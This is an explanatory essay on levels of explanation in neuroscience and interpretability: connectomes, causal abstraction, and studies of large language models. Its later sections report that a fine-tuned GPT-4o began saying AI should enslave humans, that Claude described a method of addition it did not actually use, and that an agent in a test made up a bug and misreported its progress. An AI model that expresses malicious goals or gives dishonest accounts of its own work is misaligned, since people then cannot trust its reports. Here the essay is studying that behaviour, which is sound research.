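*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, and the adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published its wiring diagram in 1986, after years of tracing neurons through electron microscope images of thin slices of the worm. Forty years later, nobody can derive the worm's full range of behaviour from that diagram.

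The diagram did help to explain particular behaviours. A worm backs away from a touch on the head and moves forward after a touch on the tail. In *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans* (1985), Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring to identify neurons that might connect the touch receptors to the muscles, then killed those neurons with a laser to see which responses disappeared. This succeeded where damaging the chip had not, probably because they tested a simple reflex and already had a hypothesis about the signal's path.

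The wiring diagram shows which neurons are connected, but it leaves out much of what determines how signals travel, including whether one neuron excites or inhibits another and how strongly. These properties are like the settings of the tunable parts in Lazebnik's radio, which a diagram of its connections would not show.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, for 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals did not spread as models based on the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which can reach cells not directly connected to the neuron that released them. In some cases, these neuropeptide signals took effect in less than a second. The measurements predicted the worm's spontaneous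 brain activity better than the anatomy did.

This is a failure of the wiring diagram, but not of low-level explanation in general. Neuropeptides and connection strengths are low-level details too, and Randi and colleagues improved their predictions by adding more of them. The worm therefore supports the philosophical argument less than it first seems to, because researchers never had a complete low-level description of it.

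### A fly model that predicts feeding and grooming

In 2024, the FlyWire collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues built a very simple model from this map and used it to make successful predictions, even though the fly has many more neurons than the worm.

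Each neuron in their model has a voltage that rises when it receives an excitatory signal, falls when it receives an inhibitory one and otherwise drifts back to its resting value. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and passes signals to the neurons it connects to. The size of each signal depends on the number of synapses between the two cells. All the neurons follow the same rule, and the model leaves out their shapes.

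When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the tube through which the fly feeds. The model also predicted which neurons were needed for this response and which would trigger it if activated. The researchers tested such predictions in living flies by switching neurons on or off with light. The model correctly predicted how some tastes interact, including how bitterness suppresses the response to sugar. Activating the model's touch-sensitive antennal neurons activated a small set of neurons already known to make the fly groom its antennae. About nine in ten of the predictions that the researchers could compare with experiments were right.

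The model needed several things besides the wiring:

- Software had examined the electron microscope images to predict which chemical each neuron releases, so the modellers could assume that some neurons excite others and some inhibit them.
- Earlier experiments supplied typical electrical properties, such as how quickly a neuron's voltage returns to rest.
- Shiu and colleagues adjusted one number, the strength of a single synapse, so that tasting sugar made the motor neuron fire at a reasonable rate.
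- Biologists had already worked out which neurons taste sugar, which sense touch and which move the proboscis.

The labels matter most for the dispute about levels. Without them, the model would have produced the same pattern of activity, but nobody could have read it as a prediction about feeding. So the fly is good evidence that low-level structure can explain some behaviour, including which parts that behaviour depends on, but it doesn't show that researchers can do without functional terms such as "sugar" and "feeding".

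The behaviours, extending the proboscis and cleaning the antennae, are also limited to quick responses with fairly short paths from sensory neurons to motor neurons. The model has no body and doesn't learn. It leaves out neuropeptides and hunger, so it can't explain why a hungry fly and a full one may respond differently to the same drop of sugar. Its neurons are silent until someone activates them, so it can't show how inhibition changes ongoing activity.

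In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used another method to fill in missing details of the fly's visual system. They knew the wiring, but not the strengths of the connections or the properties of the cells. They assumed that the system's job was to detect motion, and trained a network with the fly's wiring to do this. The network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. In Marr's terms, an assumption at the computational level helped them infer details at the implementation level.

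Later work suggests why wiring was enough for feeding but might not be for less direct behaviour. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied artificial networks in which signals can travel in loops. They gave two networks identical connections but different cell properties, and trained the second to imitate the first. The wiring often hardly constrained the network's activity, so a model with the right connections could still predict it wrongly. Recordings from a small subset of the cells were often enough to correct the predictions for the rest.

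In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what a cell responds to with what it connects to. They found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected.

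## How to test a high-level description against the inside of a neural network

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial neural network and set any of them to any value, which nobody can yet do with a mouse's brain. This lets them check a high-level description of a network against its internal workings as well as its outputs.

Researchers who look only at a network's outputs face the same identifiability problem as psychologists when several models fit one experiment. Suppose a network receives three whole numbers from 0 to 9, called x, y and z, and outputs their sum. It might add x and y and then add z, or add y and z and then add x. It might also be a lookup table, with a separate unit and a stored answer for each of the 1,000 possible inputs. Someone who only compares the outputs with the correct sums can't tell these networks apart.

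One way to look inside is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts a quantity such as x + y from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) compared probes with interventions on BERT, an early language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could predict the relation between two noun phrases at almost every location tested, but interventions showed that only a few of those locations affected BERT's answer in the way the relation should.

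### Swapping part of a sum

Geiger and colleagues call their intervention an interchange intervention, and they explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y, stores it in a particular group of units, and then adds z. A researcher can test this in three steps:

1. She runs the network on a base input of 1, 2, 3, and it outputs 6.
2. She runs it on a source input of 4, 5, 6, for which S is 9, and records the activations of the units that supposedly hold S.
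3. She runs the base input again, but overwrites those units with the recorded activations and lets the rest of the network continue as usual.

If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12, which is not the correct sum for either input.

In the lookup table, the base input turns on the unit for 1, 2, 3, and the source input turns on the unit for 4, 5, 6. The output is the sum of the stored answers of all active units. Whichever group of units the researcher overwrites, the output will be 6, 15, 21 or 0, but never 12, depending on which of these two units the group includes.

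But a single successful swap doesn't prove much. Each number in this source input is 3 more than the matching number in the base input, so units that held y + z would also produce 12, as 1 + 11. A source input of 4, 7, 9 would distinguish the two cases, because the output should be 14 if the units hold x + y and 17 if they hold y + z. Researchers therefore need to test many pairs, and 1,000 inputs give a million ways to choose a base and a source. If the predictions hold for all of them, and a similar test succeeds for the units that hold z, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the two-step procedure is a causal abstraction of the network.

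### What causal abstraction requires

Formally, a high-level model is a causal abstraction of a low-level system when interventions on the model match corresponding interventions on the system. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) introduce the problem by asking when a model of someone's beliefs, desires and intentions is a faithful abstraction of a model of her neurons. They treat both as causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how each variable depends on the others.

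Their definition uses a map τ from low-level states to high-level states. For the adding network, τ turns activations into values of x, y, z, S and the total. A second map, ω, pairs interventions on the low-level model with interventions on the high-level one. For every input u and every permitted intervention i, the following must hold:

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)).

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the low-level model M_L and then translates the resulting state into high-level terms. On the right, she first translates the input (with τ_U) and the intervention, then runs the high-level model M_H. In the example, overwriting the units and reading the total gives 12, and so does setting S to 9 and adding 3.

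This equation is too easy to satisfy if researchers can choose both maps freely, as an earlier definition by Rubenstein and colleagues allowed. Suppose a switch controls a lamp in one model. In the other, the two are unconnected, but the experimenter always turns them on or off together. If ω can pair "set the switch" with "set both", each model counts as an abstraction of the other, although only one has a causal link. Beckers and Halpern rule this out by deriving ω from τ. They also require every high-level state to match some low-level state, so the high-level model can't contain possibilities the system lacks.

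In a constructive abstraction, every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart, and each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. The groups can't overlap, but some low-level variables may belong to none of them. For example, a model of an election could replace 99 voters with the vote totals of three groups of 33, provided that nothing else depends on how particular people in a group voted. A falling object's kinetic and potential energy are not a constructive abstraction of its speed, height and mass, because both energies depend on the mass. Setting the mass alone therefore doesn't correspond to any one intervention on the energies.

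Woodward's condition for when low-level detail stops mattering covered one high-level variable and one effect. Causal abstraction sets a similar condition for every variable in the high-level model at once, including the intermediate ones. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, any description that matches every high-level intervention also divides the low-level variables into separate groups. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that match the interventions without such a division, so a description might be causally accurate even if its variables have no separate places in the system. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still treats the version with separate groups as central and particularly useful for AI models.

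### Scoring the swaps

Trained networks rarely agree with a high-level model on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps in which the network's output matches the prediction / all swaps tested.

If the adding network matches the prediction in 900,000 of the million swaps, its score is 0.9. Some swaps are uninformative because they should leave the output unchanged. If the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 2, 1, 7, then S is 3 both times and the predicted output is still 6, so even units that do nothing would pass. This happens in 6.7% of swaps for the adding network, and far more often when the only outputs are "yes" and "no", where a score of 0.5 may not be evidence for the description. Geiger and colleagues paid particular attention to swaps that should change the output.

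A further complication is that a network may spread one quantity over many neurons. For example, two neurons might store S and z as

a = 0.8S − 0.6z and b = 0.6S + 0.8z,

with the output computed as 0.2a + 1.4b, which equals S + z. For the base input, a is 0.6 and b is 4.2, and for the source input they are 3.6 and 10.2. Copying only a gives an output of 6.6, and copying only b gives 14.4, so neither neuron holds S. But the researcher can recover S as 0.8a + 0.6b, replace the base's 3 with the source's 9, and convert back. Now a is 5.4 and b is 7.8, and the output is 12.

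This conversion rotates the axes along which the researcher measures the activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which trains the rotation so that the results of swaps match the high-level model's predictions as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The paper also describes a network that handles every ordinary input correctly but fails swaps under one proposed alignment. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) includes these rotated swaps in a general theory and uses the accuracy score to measure how closely a high-level model approximates a network.

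### Price limits in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied an extended version of the search to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights, much larger than the networks researchers had tested this way before. They told Alpaca to say yes if a price was between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. It was right 85% of the time.

They considered four procedures, all of which would solve the task perfectly.

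| Procedure | Intermediate result that the researchers looked for | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
| Both limits | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 |
| Midpoint | The number halfway between the limits | 0.70 |
| Whole range | The two limits as a single item | 0.72 |

With a random rotation instead of a trained one, the scores were about 0.50 for the first two procedures and 0.60 for the others. Alpaca therefore seems to compare the price with each limit. The first two procedures are compatible, because a system that checks both limits also checks the lower one. A score can exceed the model's accuracy of 0.85 because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake.

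Wu and colleagues also tested whether the rotation worked on new inputs. When they trained it with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 and tested it with $2.51 and $5.51, the score was 0.95, compared with 0.94 on the original limits. It was still 0.83 when they added irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". As a control, they repeated the search on an untrained network of the same design. Its scores reached 0.69, about the score from always choosing the more common answer, but fell to zero on all the tests with changed inputs.

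The experiment is good evidence that comparisons with the limits affect Alpaca's answers. It is weaker evidence about what happens in the remaining swaps, or about procedures that nobody tested.

### When the map does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) objects that a perfect score means nothing if researchers can use any map they like. For example, the lookup table failed when the researcher copied whole units, but it can pass if she uses a more complicated map that identifies the active unit, reads off its three numbers and adds the first two. When she replaces this sum with 9, the map turns on the unit for 4, 5, 3. The network then outputs 12 and passes, although only the map computes x + y.

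Sutter and colleagues proved that a map with a perfect score exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, as the set of all texts is.
- Each layer of the network keeps enough information to distinguish every input from every other.
- Each layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
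- The network solves the task.

The second condition matters most, because it guarantees that the map can recover the whole input from any layer. This condition is plausible but not certain for language models. The last condition means the theorem doesn't apply to untrained networks, so the evidence for the claim about them comes from experiments.

In their main experiment with language models, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models with available training checkpoints. The models read short stories in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and had to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm identifies the giver's name, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. Yet with a flexible, non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size. The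 map also worked, though less well, on trained models too small to learn the task.

These results show that a high score can come from the map, but not that researchers can match any algorithm to any network in practice. In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items were of the same type (both with equal items or both with unequal items). One of the three proposed algorithms copied the first item before computing the answer, and it never scored much above 50%, even with a non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that a larger map would have succeeded.

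### Many descriptions of one small network

Complicated maps are not the only problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to let them check all or nearly all of the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a logic function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in many ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

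Méloux and colleagues tested two such procedures with interchange interventions and found perfect matches for both. In total, 159 different ways of mapping the procedures' steps onto the neurons scored perfectly.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with circuits, which are sets of connected components proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR correctly with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate wherever its activations allowed, which gave an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit and more than 45,000 in total.

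The larger number is less of a problem for causal abstraction, because the search that produced it didn't involve swapping activations. But the 159 matches passed the interchange test. Some of them may be harmless, since Méloux and colleagues count one procedure in two places as two incompatible explanations. A computer that copies a total from a register into memory holds it in both, so someone who finds it in either place is right. Two different procedures also passed, which is harder to explain away.

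When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling at about four functions.

Language models perform many more tasks than these networks and have vastly more neurons, so it isn't clear which effect would dominate. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a network that was somewhat larger than these and distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

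### How researchers might narrow the choice

One reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotation that recovered S from two neurons. In the Pythia experiment, a linear map came close to a perfect score only after the model had been trained, and the map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability. This reply assumes that networks store quantities along straight directions in the space of activations, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some quantities are stored in other ways, and a method that assumes the hypothesis can't provide independent support for it. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even these maps may do part of the task. The restriction also doesn't answer Méloux and colleagues, who found their many explanations without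 using rotations.

A better safeguard is to require success on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear maps on names that were not in the maps' training data, the scores were low, which suggests that the maps had memorised details of particular names. The new inputs have to differ enough from the training data, since the same maps succeeded on unseen stories that used familiar names. Even success on a demanding test doesn't prove that a map has found something in the network, because a sufficiently powerful map might learn the general rule itself, as the map for the lookup table did when it added x and y.

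Researchers could also prefer simpler maps. For the largest Pythia model, a complicated map worked at every stage of training, even the beginning, while simple non-linear maps became perfect only later. This is some evidence that training organised the information in the model. To apply this preference generally, researchers would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide, and point out that an earlier debate about probes never produced one. Simplicity did not settle the choice between explanations for Méloux and colleagues either. They doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation.

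Researchers may not need a unique explanation. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, two descriptions of a network might both help an engineer predict and change its outputs. This standard is reasonable for many purposes, but someone who adopts it can't claim that the network follows one procedure and not the other. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for people who want to make that claim, such as showing that the parts an explanation omits make no difference.

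### What a passed test supports

After a high score, a researcher can say that changing certain activations has the same effects as changing a high-level variable would, for the inputs and map she used. This causal claim could have turned out false, so it is stronger than saying that the description fits the outputs or that a probe can find the variable. If the test copied whole units and used no complicated map, a perfect score for the adding network would justify saying that the network computes x + y and uses the result, but it would not show what the network does with numbers above 9.

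The score alone does not show that the description is the only correct one, and Wu and colleagues accept this even for a score of 100%. To say that a network uses one procedure instead of another, a researcher has to test both and find that the second does worse, as the midpoint procedure did in Alpaca. She should also run the same search on an untrained network, because a similar score there would suggest that the map produces the score, rather than anything the network has learned.

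A failed test is harder to interpret. The network may not compute the variable, it may store the variable in a form that the map can't capture, or the search may have settled on a poor rotation.

Most of the variables in these experiments are simple quantities with exact consequences, such as a sum or whether a price is above a limit. Descriptions in terms of goals or beliefs take more preparation to test this way. To test whether a chatbot has a certain goal, a researcher would first have to specify which other goals it could have had, and what it would have written if it had one of those instead.

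## Which level of description explains what large language models do

Marr's first question, what a system computes and why, looks unusually easy to answer for a large language model, because engineers chose what to train it to do. In the main phase of training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in stretches of text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies all three of Marr's levels to these models and recommends starting with the training objective, since people understand it better than they understand a model's behaviour or its billions of weights.

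### What the training objective predicts

A system that learns to predict text should do better when the right answer is common text, even on tasks where frequency is irrelevant. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. It also decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when they were likely sentences and 13% of the time when they were unlikely strings of words.

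Probability theory shows how this could happen. Suppose a list has 29 letters, and the model's evidence about the length favours 29 over 30 by only 3 to 2. If "30" is five times as common in text as "29", the combined odds of 29 against 30 are 3 × 1 to 2 × 5, or 3 to 10, and the model will usually answer 30. If the list has 30 letters, equally weak evidence favours the more common number, so the odds of a right answer are 3 × 5 to 2 × 1, or 15 to 2.

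GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its scores don't show how well the models of 2026 perform. McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 on o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It scored much higher overall, but still did better when the answer was probable than when it was improbable. Many current systems can also write and run a program to count the letters.

Companies also no longer train models only to predict text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the later training to follow instructions, give answers that human raters prefer and reason before responding. A full account at the computational level has to include these later objectives, which makes its predictions less straightforward.

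The objective doesn't reveal a model's method either. To study the method, Ku and colleagues borrow techniques from psychology. Models that process images can easily find an object with a unique feature. When the object is defined by a combination of features, such as a red square among red circles and blue squares, they get worse at finding it as the number of objects grows. They also sometimes attach one object's colour to another object's shape. People make similar mistakes when they have to take in many objects at a glance, which suggests that these models process the objects together and mix up features the objects share.

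Such experiments work even on models whose weights are secret, but they have the same identifiability problem as experiments on people. A model's own statements are no more reliable as a guide. GPT-4 warned against stereotypes when researchers asked it directly whether women are bad managers, but when they asked it to match the names Julia and Ben with various words, it often gave "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "management" and "salary" to Ben.

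### Where circuits belong

Researchers who look inside a model disagree about which of Marr's levels their work belongs to. Ku and colleagues use the levels differently from Keller and Eisenmann.

| Marr's level | Ku and colleagues | Keller and Eisenmann |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Predicting the next token, compared with an ideal solution | The problem that the training objective specifies |
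| Algorithmic | Representations and processes inferred from behaviour | The matrix multiplications that turn input into output |
| Implementation | Artificial neurons, circuits and patterns of activity | The logic gates of the computer |

The induction head, a circuit that continues repeated sequences, is a good test case. If a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later says "Mrs" again, the circuit finds the earlier "Mrs" and makes the word that followed it, "Okafor", more probable. An engineer could write this procedure in an ordinary programming language. In Marr's terms, the procedure belongs to the algorithmic level, while the weights that carry it out belong to the implementation level. Ku and colleagues accept that neural networks blur the line between the two levels.

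The matrix multiplications are harder to assign to a level. They are the same whether the model is adding numbers or writing a poem, so they resemble the fixed basic operations that Pylyshyn called the functional architecture. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers know a language model's hardware, program and objective but still can't predict many of its abilities from them. Engineers lack a description of what training produced.

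### Explaining a network by how engineers made it

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubted that anyone would find a short description of what training produces. They argued that people understand a network best through its objective, architecture and learning rule. Engineers can write all three in under a hundred lines of code and use them to build new networks, whereas a list of trained weights is of little use beyond the task the network already does.

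Their argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go at the highest level, and each new rule still leaves much to learn. Recognising objects is more like Go. It relies on facts that no general principle implies, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. A network that knows as much about the world as people do must store many such facts, so any description short enough to understand would leave out most of what makes the network work.

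Lillicrap and Kording also reject a popular comparison between brains and gases. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, but each cell in a brain may be unique and may carry effects of experiences from long ago.

This is a strong argument against a short description of everything a network knows, but a weaker one against a short description of one ability, since the rules for adding two numbers are much simpler than the facts about balloons. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that someone might find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. As a demanding test of such a language, they suggest that people should be able to use it to write a powerful network without training it. The Breakout networks that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote pass a very small version of this test.

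The recipe also leaves many specific questions unanswered. Two models with the same objective, architecture and learning rule can behave quite differently after training on different examples, and people often want to know why a particular model gave a particular answer.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with an approximate copy made of features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that stand for something recognisable. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened which others on a single prompt.

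Researchers found that the model used two main paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the answer, using features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60, and arrived at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, with a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which gives a number that ends in 5. The model then combined the two results. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95, because no other number in that range ends in 5.

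The researchers also asked the model how it had reached 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but it isn't what the researchers found inside the model.

A description of the problem can't distinguish these methods, because the till, the child and Claude all compute the same sum. A description of the chips can't either, because they would multiply matrices in the same way for any method. Only the algorithmic level therefore explains how Claude adds. The training objective helps to explain the false account. Claude's training text contains many explanations of addition by people who carry digits, so it learned to write such explanations. Producing correct sums was a separate task, for which it learned a different method.

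Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark describe arithmetic in language models differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), they report that three smaller models represent numbers along a spiral and add by combining rotations. The two accounts may be compatible, because a circle that repeats every ten numbers can record a last digit, so "rotation" and "last-digit feature" could both describe similar activity. But Kantamneni and Tegmark studied other models, and neither team showed that its account was the only one that fits.

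Lindsey and colleagues' method also has limits. Its copy of the model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and they said their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a short prompt could take a person hours to analyse.

### How insecure code produced a malicious character

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The retrained model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

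The researchers knew the objective, the architecture, the learning rule and all 6,000 examples, but the result surprised them. One of their controls suggests an explanation. When they trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that users said they needed it for a computer security class, that copy didn't become malicious.

The difference makes sense if training changes what sort of character the model portrays. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the assistant's replies come from a helpful author rather than a malicious one, and that a malicious author is ten times as likely as a helpful one to hide a security flaw in someone's code. After three such examples, the odds are even. If the user asked for insecure code to teach a class, a helpful author would supply it too, so the examples don't shift the odds. Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation,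 but Ku and colleagues note that models of ideal inference can be useful even when a system only roughly approximates them.

In June 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported evidence for this explanation from inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large collection. Several features became more active after the extra training. They called the most important one a "toxic persona" feature because it responded most strongly to the words of morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this feature made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage.

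Explaining the behaviour in terms of a character accounts for its spread from code to other subjects, which a list of changed weights would not. The explanation also passed a causal test. But the feature's name is a summary that the researchers wrote after reading the texts that activated it, and other features contributed to the behaviour. The researchers could find the feature only by measuring activations. Someone relying on the training objective would have had to guess that a "character" was the right thing to look for.

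### A workspace in the middle layers

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic started from global workspace theory, the high-level theory on which LIDA is based, and asked whether Claude has anything like the shared workspace the theory describes. Anthropic published a plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models*, on 6 July 2026.

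For every token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for each token it could write next. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the patterns in earlier layers that make the model ready to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They calculated how a tiny change in an earlier layer would affect the last layer, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

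J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(earlier layer).

Here h is the list of numbers, and the fraction is the rate at which the last layer changes when the earlier one does. Mathematicians call a table of such rates a Jacobian, so the researchers called their tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. To use it, they multiply an earlier layer's activations by J and then convert the result into scores as the model normally does, which gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts matters because a pattern may lead to a certain word in one text for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

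In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the list contained "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, though the model wrote neither number.

#### Swapping a spider for an ant

Finding a word in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it, so the researchers also changed the activations. They gave Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and the model answered 8. Each word in the lens has its own direction in the space of activations. The researchers swapped the values along the "spider" and "ant" directions, so that 5 and 1, for example, would become 1 and 5, and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered 6.

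Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this, swapping the step produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animal took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against the possible objection that the "spider" direction already contains a little of "8". If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

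The same word can also serve several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the right answer, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

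#### What goes on without the workspace

The most distinctive evidence is that the swaps left some tasks unaffected. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

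Here is how four tasks came out when they did this with eight passages:

| Task | What happened after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | The answer changed on nearly every trial |
| Use the language to answer another question | The answer changed on nearly every trial |
| Continue the passage | Almost no effect |
| Notice a sentence in another language | Almost no effect |

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, not counting those for words the model was about to say. The model could still classify the mood of a text and extract answers from a passage, but its score on questions with an unstated middle step fell close to zero when the removal was heaviest. Its performance on school mathematics fell much less if it wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

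The theory also led to a prediction about training. If a model reasons with patterns that represent what it might say, changing what it would say about a situation should change what it does there. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles when it was interrupted during a task. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the J-lens directions for words such as "honest" and "ethical", the score rose to 0.22.

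The researchers predicted an effect and then produced it, which supports a high-level description better than a good fit to existing data would. Their map, J, is also less open to Sutter and colleagues' objection to causal abstraction, because it is fixed, linear and derived from the model's own responses. The many cases in which the swaps failed remain unexplained.

#### What the critics accept

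The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it shows "prompt" and "injection" as two entries, though they form one idea. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't make sense of some of its lists or predict which tasks will depend on the workspace. The patterns they found account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic invited three responses and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory for the brain, welcomed the parallel but listed several differences. In people, information enters the workspace either suddenly and completely or not at all, and activity that loops between brain regions keeps it there. A language model passes information through its layers in one direction,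 although each token it writes becomes input for the next. Dehaene and Naccache also noted that the J-lens finds around 25 active words at a time, far more than the three or four items that human working memory is usually thought to hold.

Their first draft led to new experiments, in which the researchers gave the model an artificial blend of two country names in varying proportions. Early layers reflected the blend, while the middle layers settled sharply on one country or the other. Other analyses suggested that the 25 words usually belong to only a few coherent ideas. Both results make the comparison with the brain more convincing, though Dehaene and Naccache still find it unclear whether the model's limits are like human ones.

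Butlin and colleagues separate three claims of increasing strength. The first is that a model has a set of representations that it can report and reason with. The second is that such representations influence one another in a single stream through shared mechanisms. The third is that a full workspace connects specialised modules. They consider the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second. Nobody has shown that the rest of the model consists of modules, as the third claim requires.

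Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but takes no position on whether it resembles a global workspace. Swapping the answer in Qwen worked about as well as swapping the middle step on some prompts, so a general association with France might explain the result on those prompts without any chain of reasoning.

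The workspace describes how a model organises its activity, much as a cognitive architecture describes a mind. It explains why one intervention changes the answer to a question about authors without affecting the Spanish prose, which neither the training objective nor a list of weights would reveal. It doesn't settle whether the model has experiences. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, argue that the answer depends partly on which level of description matters for consciousness. Their illustrative estimates for current language models ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions about that level and the reading of the evidence.

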